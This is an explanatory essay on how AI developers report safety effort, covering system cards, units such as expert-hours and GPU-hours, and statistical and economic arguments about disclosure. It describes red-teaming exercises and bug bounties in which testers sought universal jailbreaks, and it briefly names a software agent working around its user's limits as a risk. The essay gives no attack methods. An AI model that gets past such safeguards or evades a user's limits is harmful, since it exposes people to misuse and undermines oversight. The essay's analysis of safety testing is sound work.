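# How AI developers report the effort they spend on safety

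## What safety effort is and where developers report it

Safety effort is the people, time, computing power and money that an AI developer puts into finding and reducing a model's risks. Those risks include a chatbot helping someone build a weapon and a software agent working around the limits its user has set. Developers report this effort mostly in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. A card can contain hundreds of test results but only a few numbers on the work behind them, such as how many outside testers there were or how many days they had with the model.

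### System cards

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each model release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers topics including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's own tendency to misbehave, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside organisations ran the others. The company also issues periodic risk reports on all its models together, so the full account of its safety work is split between two series published on different schedules. Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help, for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, so the effort spent on one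 release doesn't reliably indicate the effort spent on the next.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. In late November 2026 the page listed recent cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, several addenda for updated versions of older models, and a "model card" for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. The cards can change after publication, so anyone who quotes a number from one needs to note the date of the version. For example, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on July 9 with a change log, and on August 3 OpenAI added a passage on an automated attacker.

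Other companies use other names and formats. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta, mostly on the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram, and notes that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" and Google "model cards". It warns that the lack of a common structure will confuse buyers who try to compare products. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) points out that, despite the different name, Google DeepMind's model cards contain much the same safety material as other companies' system cards.

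The format descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, often dated 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Their main worry was bias, such as face-recognition software that failed on darker-skinned women, and they wanted developers to break test results down by group. The template has nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. It has no prompt about how many people tested the model, for how long, with what computing power or at what cost. The closest items are a question about the developer's risk mitigation strategies and a suggestion to mention any review by an external board or testing with a specific community. Mitchell and colleagues mention the pay of annotators, the people who label data,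 but leave it to the dataset's separate documentation. They also made the form flexible, and conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)".

Meta adopted the term "system card" in February 2022. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype meant to explain the Instagram feed to users. It argued that such a product combines many models, so a card for one of them does not describe the whole. The card became a safety document for a powerful general-purpose model with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic released a model card for Claude 2 the same year, and Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* promised one with every future release.

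OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) describes "the work done to prepare" the image generator for release, mostly in words rather than numbers. Much of the work was red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list what a developer "might choose to disclose" about red teaming. The list covers the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions, but not hours or headcounts.

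California has since set a legal minimum. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report by the model's release. A system card with the required items counts as the report. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A third-party evaluator is a public or private organisation outside the developer that tests a model. The law does not define "extent", which could mean people, hours or days, so a developer could plausibly comply with a sentence that names the organisations. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which would presumably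 cover an invented number of testing hours.

Smaller developers document even less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but safety-critical information was often missing. The study found eleven recurring categories of content, which include safety evaluation but not the work that went into it.

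### Effort figures and result figures

An effort figure measures what went into safety work, as opposed to a result figure, which measures what testing found. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives an effort figure when it reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse. It also gives a result figure from a separate test of clearly harmful requests, in which 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product normally adds).

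A count of prompts measures effort if it includes every prompt that testers sent, but it reports a finding if it includes only those that got past the safeguards. OpenAI's cards use the phrase "reasoning effort" for the amount of thinking that a model does on a problem, which is unrelated to safety effort.

Neither kind of figure is easy to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that earlier card, because those results depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Outsiders can still run public tests on a released model and compare scores, but they have to rely on the developer or the testers for the number of hours spent.

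### The units

A count of testers is the simplest measure of effort. It gives some idea of how broad the testing was, since fifty people from different fields will probably try more kinds of attack than five. It leaves out how long each person worked, so a tester who logged in once counts as much as one who worked for a month.

An expert-hour is one hour of work by one skilled tester. The total is the number of testers multiplied by the average hours each worked, so 100 testers for one hour and one tester for 100 hours both come to 100 expert-hours. The 100 testers bring more initial ideas than one person would, but only the single tester has time to develop an attack that takes days to build. A total in expert-hours is therefore much more informative when reported with the number of testers, though an hour from a beginner still counts the same as an hour from a leading specialist.

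Developers often publish hours without making clear whether they mean expert-hours, the total time worked by all the experts, or the length of the exercise. Anthropic describes an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models for a 16-hour task. If the exercise lasted 16 hours and all five biologists worked throughout, the biologists alone put in 80 expert-hours.

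Even one tester's hours need a counting rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes how its researchers estimated the time that testers spent looking for universal jailbreaks, input methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests with no redesign for each. They divided time into blocks of equal length *d* and counted a tester as active in any block with at least one query:

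estimated hours = number of active blocks × *d*

Suppose a tester sends queries at 9:02, 9:05 and 9:50. With ten-minute blocks starting on the hour, two blocks are active and the estimate is 20 minutes. With half-hour blocks, the estimate is 60 minutes. To choose the block length *d*, the researchers surveyed testers partway through the programme and took the length that brought the total from the logs closest to the total that 69 respondents reported. They warned that people may overstate their own hours. Any overstatement would carry over into *d* and then into the estimate for the whole programme.

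The access window is the calendar time during which a third-party evaluator can use a model before release. It limits how much work the evaluator can do but doesn't measure that work. In a ten-day window, ten people may work full-time, or one person may work for two afternoons. The version tested also matters. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish early snapshots without safety measures from versions with some or all of them, and note that findings on an early snapshot may be obsolete once the developer updates the system.

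Machines do most of the work in automated red teaming, and the unit of effort is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one graphics processor, the chip that runs most large AI models. Chips differ in speed, so OpenAI converts its totals to hours on Nvidia's A100 and reports them as "A100e GPU hours", with "e" for equivalent. If a newer chip does the work of three A100s, then 1,000 of them running for 100 hours make 300,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. The total measures the scale of a search but is a poor guide to its quality, because repeating one failed attack a million times may use as much computing power as trying a million different attacks.

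The usual alternative to a headcount of safety staff is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which adds part-time work up into whole jobs. Two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE. Unlike a headcount, this accounts for divided time, but someone has to decide which work counts as safety.

Money is the only unit that can combine staff, contractors and chips in one total. But a developer that pays higher salaries, or charges its safety team more for the company's own chips, will report higher spending for the same work. Shares, such as the percentage of all staff or computing power that goes to safety, let readers compare large and small companies. However, a share can fall while the effort grows. If a company's safety staff doubles from 50 to 100 while its whole workforce grows from 500 to 2,000, the share drops from 10% to 5%.

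### The reporting boundary

Each of these units depends on a reporting boundary, the rule for which people, hours or machines count towards a figure. Suppose a developer's safety team has 30 employees, 12 of whom spend half their time on ordinary product work. Other departments lend the team 20 engineers for one day a week, and before a release it hires 50 outside testers for four weeks. The team's reported size can vary widely depending on which of these people the developer counts and how it counts part-time and temporary work.

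- By time that its own members spend on safety, it is 24 FTE: 18 full-time people and 12 at half-time.
- By names on the organisation chart, it is 30.
- By everyone who did safety work for the release, it is 100.

All three answers are true, and the gap between the smallest and the largest comes mostly from people who were there briefly. Over a year, the lent engineers add 4 FTE and the outside testers a little under 4, so the headcount of 100 amounts to about 32 FTE.

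Totals for computing time and working hours can also differ in what they include. A GPU-hour total may cover only the attacking program, or it may also cover the model under attack and failed runs. An hours total may or may not include preparation and report writing. Safety training is harder to classify because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it a better product. One honest developer could count that training as safety work while another counts it as product development.

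The table gives a rough ranking of the units by how often developers publish them.

| Kind of effort figure | Usual form | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Number of experts, or names of outside organisations | Often |
| Hours of testing | Total for one outside team or one exercise | Sometimes |
| Access window | Days or weeks before release | Sometimes |
| GPU-hours | Total for one automated search | Sometimes |
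| Safety staff | Headcount or FTE | Almost never |
| Money | Spending on safety per model or per year | Almost never |
| Share of a total | Part of staff, computing power or budget | Almost never |

The figures that do appear mostly describe single exercises, and a reader cannot add them up into a company's whole safety effort.

There are three main views on whether and how developers should report safety effort. The first is that they should publish effort figures, so that readers can tell how hard a developer looked for problems before reporting that a model was safe. The second is that results matter more than effort, so developers should be judged on what their tests find and how their models behave. The third is that developers should report effort in confidence to regulators and auditors, who can ask questions and check records without making sensitive details public.

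## The case for publishing effort figures

Supporters of publication want every safety result to come with details of who did the testing, how skilled they were, how long they had and how much computing power they used. Some also want regular company-wide totals, so that outsiders can see what share of a developer's resources goes to safety. No single document sets out the whole view, and its parts come from papers that mostly argue for something broader.

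Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could push AI companies to act more safely if they had standardised information. One of their proposals is quarterly disclosure of spending on computing power, including spending on safety work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls for developers to disclose whether and how they have stress-tested the safeguards on models they use internally, including their attempts to bypass those safeguards.

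The best-known demand about safety effort comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The demand concerns the amount of effort rather than its disclosure, but without effort figures, nobody outside a company can tell how close its spending comes to a third.

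### What a clean result is worth

A developer that reports "no serious flaw found" may have looked for an afternoon or for a year. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares this with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators required trials large enough to detect the relevant harm. A drug company that reported no side effects without saying how many patients it tested would not be convincing, and the same is true of a developer that reports no flaws without saying how many hours it spent on red teaming.

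Some simple mathematics shows how much the hours matter. Suppose testers find flaws of a certain kind at a constant average rate of *r* per expert-hour, so that *r* = 0.01 means one flaw per 100 hours. Divide a test of *T* hours into *n* short, equal slices. The chance of a find in any one slice is about *rT/n*, so the chance of finding nothing in all of them is (1 − *rT/n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches a standard limit:

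chance of no finds in *T* hours = e^(−*rT*)

A clean result is possible at any rate, but it becomes less likely as the rate rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*T*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a test finds no flaws in 10 hours, the upper bound on the flaw rate is one every 3.3 hours. After 10,000 hours without a flaw, it falls to one every 3,333 hours. A reader can't calculate any bound if the developer doesn't publish *T*, the number of hours tested.

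Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gives enough detail for a real example. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Contestants tried to get past the safeguards against cyberattacks. By June 5 the public part of the contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed to represent "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. With *T* = 1,000, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 333 hours.

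The contest doesn't rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A thousand attackers could put in 333 hours by trying for 20 minutes each. If the rate were that high, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak, and a single person who found one could post the method online for others to use.

Developers describe their goals in terms of attackers' time. Anthropic expects its safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and tries to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Readers can judge such goals only if they know how long testers spent. The bounty's contestants spent 333 hours, which a team of ten working eight hours a day would reach in a little over four days. Even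 if the contestants were all top experts, their clean result would only just support Anthropic's goal for a team of that size.

The table applies the same calculation to other tests in the Fable 5 card. Anthropic asked the outside companies 10a Labs and ALICE to attack the safeguards. The public contest had two successes, so the equivalent bound is about 6.3/*T*.

| Test | Hours | Outcome | 95% upper bound |
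|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, universal jailbreaks | About 1,000 | None | One per 333 hours |
| Public bounty, jailbreaks for a single task | About 1,000 | Two | One per 159 hours |
| 10a Labs, one ransomware task | About 20 | No success | One per 7 hours |
| Private bounty | Not given | No success in 2,000 submissions | Unknown |
| ALICE, set of cyber tasks | Not given | No task completed | Unknown |

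Only participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself. Public contestants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind very similar safeguards. If each private submission took as little time as a public attempt, the 2,000 submissions would total only 20 hours. They may well have taken much longer, but readers can't tell from the card.

### Skill, access and the constant rate

The rule of three assumes a constant success rate, which human attackers don't have. Suppose beginners with no real chance of success put in 950 of the bounty's 1,000 hours. The experts then worked only 50 hours, so the upper bound on their rate is one success per 17 hours.

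Some attacks also take more time to build than most contestants are willing to spend. Trajectory Labs, another of Anthropic's outside testers, needed five days just to adapt one of its existing attacks to the final safeguards. But people tend to try their best ideas first, so the last hundred hours of a long contest may be worth less than the first hundred.

The number of hours is uncertain. It implies one attempt every 36 seconds, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it converted attempts into hours. If "on the order of 1,000" covers anything from 300 to 3,000, the bound could be anywhere from one per 100 hours to one per 1,000. The company sounded more certain at launch, when the technology news site ITPro quoted it as reporting no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed a larger total, thousands of hours of red teaming by the US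 government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. A larger total gives a tighter bound only if everyone was looking for the same kind of flaw under similar conditions, so what the total includes matters as much as its size.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in other models much faster. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert red teaming to develop one against the model's cyber safeguards, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. If experts found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 333 hours, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding one in six hours. Even if five people worked for those six hours, making 30 expert-hours, the chance would be only about 9%. According to the system card for the next model,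 GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and these were "often developed within hours".

The models, safeguards and test conditions differed, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI's safeguards were 50 times weaker than Anthropic's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring system and live feedback on what that system flagged, none of which real attackers have. The bounty's contestants were more restricted than real attackers. They couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which prevented heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI also changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour attack, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking whether the final version resisted attacks better.

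Companies also define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. OpenAI requires success across many different prohibited requests, and as a first check it asked its private testers to show that an attack worked on multiple examples. An attack could count as universal at one company but not at the other. Companies and researchers can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred at all. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

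The institute has warned against comparing its times. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a longer attack. It said in the Fable 5 card that these times did not measure how robust the safeguards were. The testing window was short, and the institute had spent part of it adapting its methods to a new kind of task.

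Effort is more informative when the same experts measure it consistently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This difference is strong evidence against one constant rate for all models, but it also shows that hours can reflect real differences between them.

Because hours of testing vary in value, Kaur changes what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Its value depends on how well the expert's method separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. When the harm is rare, it would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list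 of prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants developers to try each method on a model with a known dangerous capability and publish the success rate, which almost none of them do.

Publishing the hours spent on a test helps readers interpret the result, although one objection is that hours vary so much in quality that a total would mislead people. That variation exists whether or not a developer publishes the total. Readers who know that a test consisted of 1,000 hours in a public contest with little automation can discount it accordingly. They can't do that if they know only that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The 3/*T* bound is best read as a rough limit for testers and conditions like those in the test. A more basic question is whether effort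 is worth measuring at all, since results are what matter to users.

### Checking promises

Developers make some promises about effort itself, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, and others about disclosing it. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI promises to publish "the scope of testing performed" for major releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage, which also allows the company to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. "Scope" is as vague as "extent" in the California law, and a list of topics might satisfy the promise. Outsiders could check more if the company published the number of testers, the hours they spent and the dates of testing.

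Comparable figures would also let readers check claims about progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. That may be true, but readers can't compare the two releases because the GPT-5.5 card gives no headcount or total hours for its outside campaigns against cyber misuse.

The one-third target is a demand rather than a promise, but it would be just as hard to check. Checking it would require each company's spending on safety and its total spending on AI research and development. To show how little effort went into safety, Bengio and colleagues fell back on an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, which leaves out companies' unpublished work. Their transparency proposals mostly concern what governments and outside auditors should be able to see, so the paper makes a clearer case for collecting the figures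 than for publishing them.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that enforcing a safety share requires someone to see how a developer uses its computing power. It also discusses the objection that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. Suppose a company spends $100 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety. If it starts counting the $250 million it already spends on making its models follow instructions as safety research, its safety share rises from 10% to 35%. The company then meets the one-third target even though its work hasn't changed.

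Supporters can answer that the company should publish its reporting boundary with the figure, and recalculate the previous year's figure whenever the boundary changes. In the example, the previous year's recalculated figure would also be about 35%, so readers would see that nothing had improved. Recalculating wouldn't settle whether teaching a model to follow instructions is safety work, but it would keep readers from mistaking relabeled work for a change in effort. It would depend on honest accounts, which the public can't inspect.

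### Seeing a race

Competition gives developers a reason to cut testing short. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may seek an advantage by pushing capabilities forward while cutting corners on safety. Two developers might each prefer to test for six weeks, but if each suspects that the other will stop after three, each may stop after three without the public or its rival knowing. If developers published regular figures, each could see that its rival was still testing for six weeks, and everyone could see if one stopped early.

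The published record shows some signs of time pressure. The UK institute's findings on Fable 5 were interim because it was still testing the model when Anthropic released it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the private bounty's short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. One release can't show a trend, but publishing the same few figures for every release would show, for example, whether access windows were shrinking and when an evaluator had no access at all. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK institute pre-release access to that model, though similar American organisations had it. Readers could have learned this from the model's card if every card listed each regular evaluator's access window.

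Publishing effort figures only helps if somebody acts on them, and Tomei and colleagues look to the market to do so. An insurer that prices by risk could charge more to cover a poorly tested model, and a large customer could refuse to buy it. Quarterly figures would be more useful to both than system cards, because they would also show cuts made between releases.

Hours can fall because better automated tools replace human testers, so a decline is not always bad news. More seriously, publication could speed up the race it is meant to expose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that if developers suddenly saw a competitor move more computing power into internal AI research, they might start racing to keep up. The paper still favours disclosing stress tests, although it accepts that disclosing details of internal security could create risks of its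 own and damage a company's reputation.

The worry about racing applies mainly to computing power for building more capable models. Publishing the number of hours that outside experts spent attacking a safeguard gives rivals little reason to speed up. Company-wide figures are more sensitive, but a share on its own doesn't reveal how large a company's operations are. If a developer reports that safety receives 10% of its computing power, rivals can't work out the total unless it also reports an absolute number, such as 5 million GPU-hours for safety, which would imply a total of 50 million. A developer could therefore publish a share for the whole company and absolute numbers only for individual tests.

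Even the share of effort spent on safety tells rivals something, because a sudden fall suggests that other work is growing faster than safety work. The public would want to know about the same change. Publishing the figure six months late would make it less useful to rivals, but it would also come too late to warn anyone about a model already on sale.

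## The case for judging results and keeping effort private

The opposing view is that the public should judge developers by what their tests find and how their models behave. A developer that releases a safe model after fifty hours of testing has done its job, and more hours would not make up for harm the model caused. On this view, effort figures are only a rough guide to safety, which results show directly, and developers have good reasons to keep those figures private.

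### Effort as an input

Suppose two companies each find and fix the same 40 flaws. Company A's experts spent 2,000 hours attacking the model by hand. Company B built a program that writes attacks, and its experts spent only 200 hours directing it. The two models are equally safe as far as those flaws go. The expected number of flaws found is the rate of finding them multiplied by the hours spent, so a reader who sees only the hours would think Company A was ten times as careful, when its method found 0.02 flaws per hour and Company B's found 0.2.

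OpenAI's published GPU-hours for automated red teaming have fallen, and readers can't tell from the total alone whether its methods improved or it tested less thoroughly. In its answers to a survey by academic researchers, published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google called the total computing power used to build a model an "increasingly flawed proxy" for the model's capabilities or risks because models are becoming more efficient. Google wasn't discussing safety work, but the same reasoning applies to it, since a better search finds more flaws per GPU-hour.

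Publishing effort figures may also change how developers do the work. Suppose specialists cost $500 an hour, beginners cost $50, and a developer has $150,000 to spend on red teaming. It can buy 300 hours from specialists or 3,000 from beginners. If customers or regulators expect at least 1,000 hours, the developer has a reason to hire beginners even when specialists would find more problems. It could also pad the total by having testers repeat old attacks. The accounting researchers Einhorn and Ziv (2007) study a more general version of this problem in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities*. They argue that because accounts capture some of a firm's activities better than others, what the firm discloses is linked to how it operates.

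The risk that developers will pad their effort figures is a stronger objection to setting targets than to publishing the figures, because a developer gains little from inflating a number that nobody rewards. Developers can also game result figures, for example by training a model to refuse the exact prompts in a well-known test, which raises the refusal rate without making the model much safer.

Readers can judge some results without an effort figure. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a weakness, however long the testers took to find it. When testers find no problem, someone who cares only about results can consistently ask for the success rates that Kaur proposed, because how often a method detects a known dangerous capability is itself a result. Until developers publish such rates, the hours spent testing are one of the few clues to how hard the testers looked.

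The time experts need to break a safeguard is also a result, even though it is measured in hours. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that figure measures the strength of the safeguards as well as the institute's work. A developer that published only results would therefore still have to publish some figures in hours.

### Stated and inferred reasons for silence

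Developers' most systematic explanations of what they withhold are their answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 questions, three of which come close to safety effort. They cover how the company divides computing power among its teams, how it organises its staff, with headcounts or proportions for each team, and what the model cost to build. The sample answers allot 15% of computing power and 24 employees to safety, so a company that answered in the same detail would have published effort figures.

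IBM, Writer and DeepSeek were among the few companies to disclose how they divide computing power. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer described their organisation in enough detail, and only IBM and Writer gave a cost.

Anthropic's explanation is the most specific about staff. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company says it is constantly hiring and team roles shift, so it can't provide reliable headcounts. It adds that publishing them could be a security risk for employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. For computing power and cost, it says only that the information is proprietary, a reason it gives in the same words for 27 of the 100 questions.

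Google says that disclosing a model's cost could expose its research investments and product roadmaps to competitors. It gives no reason for withholding how it divides its computing power. It describes "a broad range of matrixed teams", meaning that staff work across several departments, but doesn't present this as a reason for withholding information about staff. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for all three questions, with no explanation.

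Analysts give other reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks, and that companies may treat computing power as a competitive advantage. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also mentions legal exposure and trade secrets, but in connection with training data and model details.

| Reason for silence | Who gave it | What it was about |
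|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | Anthropic | Division of computing power; cost of the model |
| Roles change too often for reliable headcounts | Anthropic | Staff |
| Security risk to employees | Anthropic | Staff |
| Reveals investments and product plans to rivals | Google | Cost of the model |
| Poor guide to capabilities or risks | Google | Total computing power |
| Risk of lawsuits | Wan and colleagues | Results of risk tests |
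| Computing power as a competitive advantage | Wan and colleagues | Computing power and infrastructure |

An effort figure could be used against a company in court, although none of the three companies mentioned lawsuits in its answers on computing power, staff or cost. If a company spent 74 hours testing its cyber safeguards and a rival spent 500, a lawyer for the victim of a cyberattack could present the difference as negligence. The company might have had better testers, but it would have to convince a judge or jury of that. A detailed list of hours might also help attackers, who could concentrate on the topics that received the least testing.

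These reasons vary in strength. A headcount goes out of date as roles shift, but a company can publish the number of full-time equivalents on a given day. The risk to employees seems small if the company names nobody, and the index accepts proportions instead of headcounts. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google withhold some information on security grounds, yet publicly describe how they protect their models from theft. Both companies apparently think it is safe to publish a general description but not the details.

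Google's worry about rivals applies mainly to company-wide spending, which could reveal a large project. The risk of lawsuits is the hardest reason to dismiss, because it applies even to a true and carefully explained figure. But there is less direct evidence that it influences developers than there is for the other reasons.

### What readers should infer from silence

Readers can still draw conclusions when a developer withholds its figures. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, the buyer should assume that the hidden information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year in an article on warranties and product quality.

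Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows the quality of its own work, can prove it without difficulty or expense, and wants readers to rate its work as highly as possible.

1. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer is average, at 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing.
2. Once those developers publish, readers know that the silent ones are between 0 and 0.5, and assume 0.25. Every developer above 0.25 now gains by publishing.
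3. The assumption about silent developers falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero. In the end, only the very worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this unravelling. It clearly hasn't happened with safety effort, since almost no developer publishes its safety staff or spending. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary disclosure*, showed that a cost of disclosure is enough to stop it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, presents a simplified version. Let *c* be the cost of publishing, measured on the same scale as quality, and let *T* be the quality at which a developer does equally well by publishing and by staying silent:

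*T* − *c* = average quality of silent developers

The left side is what the developer at the threshold gets from publishing, after the cost. The right side is what readers assume about it if it says nothing. Every developer below *T* stays silent, and quality is spread evenly, so the silent developers average *T*/2:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

If the cost is 0.1, every developer below 0.2 stays silent, and readers correctly assume that silent developers average 0.1. A developer with a quality of 0.15 would get 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 0.1. A developer at 0.3 would get 0.2 by publishing and only 0.1 by staying silent, so it publishes. The silent share is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent. At 0.5 or more, nobody gains by publishing.

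Lawsuits, lost secrets and the work of counting hours are all costs of this kind. Even if only developers below 0.5 faced a legal cost of 0.1 and the rest could publish at no cost, the threshold would still be 0.2, because a developer at 0.2 would face the same choice as before.

The model also helps explain why developers might prefer that nobody published. Publication raises readers' estimates of some developers and lowers their estimates of others, but the average stays at 0.5. When publishing costs 0.1, 80% of developers publish, so developers lose 0.08 on average. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing, but that disclosure can still benefit society. If AI developers published, customers could avoid the worst of them, and rivals could learn from the best.

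Ronald Dye offered another explanation in 1985, which Smith also covers. Readers may not know whether a silent firm has the information. Suppose that 25 of 100 developers have never counted their safety hours, and that publishing is free for the other 75. The 25 have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 0.5. Among the 75, the 25 developers with quality below one-third stay silent, and their average is one-sixth. The silent group of 50 therefore averages one-third, which is what a developer at the threshold would get by publishing. Weak developers benefit because readers can't distinguish them from developers that never counted.

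If a share *p* of developers has no figure and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's condition gives a threshold of √*p*/(1 + √*p*). With *p* at 1%, the threshold falls from one-third to about 0.09. A rule that made developers keep records would therefore pressure them to publish, even if it didn't require them to.

The two explanations suit different figures. A developer that pays an outside company by the hour almost certainly knows how many hours it bought, so if it doesn't report them, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason. The developer may not know how many full-time equivalents work on safety, especially if its engineers divide their time between safety and product work. Anthropic's answer about shifting roles fits Dye's explanation, since readers can't tell whether Anthropic has a reliable internal count.

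### Choosing the most flattering measure

In the models so far, each developer has one figure to report, but real developers can choose among several, such as the number of testers, hours, days of access or GPU-hours, or the share of spending. Milgrom considers a salesman who has many pieces of data, reports the most favourable ones and withholds the rest.

Suppose each developer has five measures of effort, each spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unrelated to the others, and publishes only its best. The best of the five averages 5/6, or about 0.83. A careful reader who saw that figure would know that the four missing ones must be lower, and would expect them to average half of it, or about 0.42. The reader's estimate for all five would then be (0.83 + 4 × 0.42)/5, or about 0.5, which is average. A reader who took 0.83 as typical of all five would think that the average developer was excellent.

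If developers choose in this way, different companies should report effort in different units, and a company should switch units when its usual figure starts to look bad. The scattered effort figures in system cards fit the first prediction, but they are weak evidence. One team may have recorded its hours while another didn't, and perhaps nobody planned which figures to include. Some published figures are also unflattering. Anthropic disclosed that 10a Labs spent only about 20 hours on a ransomware task, although it could have left the number out, as it did for ALICE.

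Companies in other industries also publish more bad news than the theory predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers forecast bad results. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or may fear lawsuits if they hide a problem. So the fear of lawsuits can push a developer towards disclosure as well as away from it.

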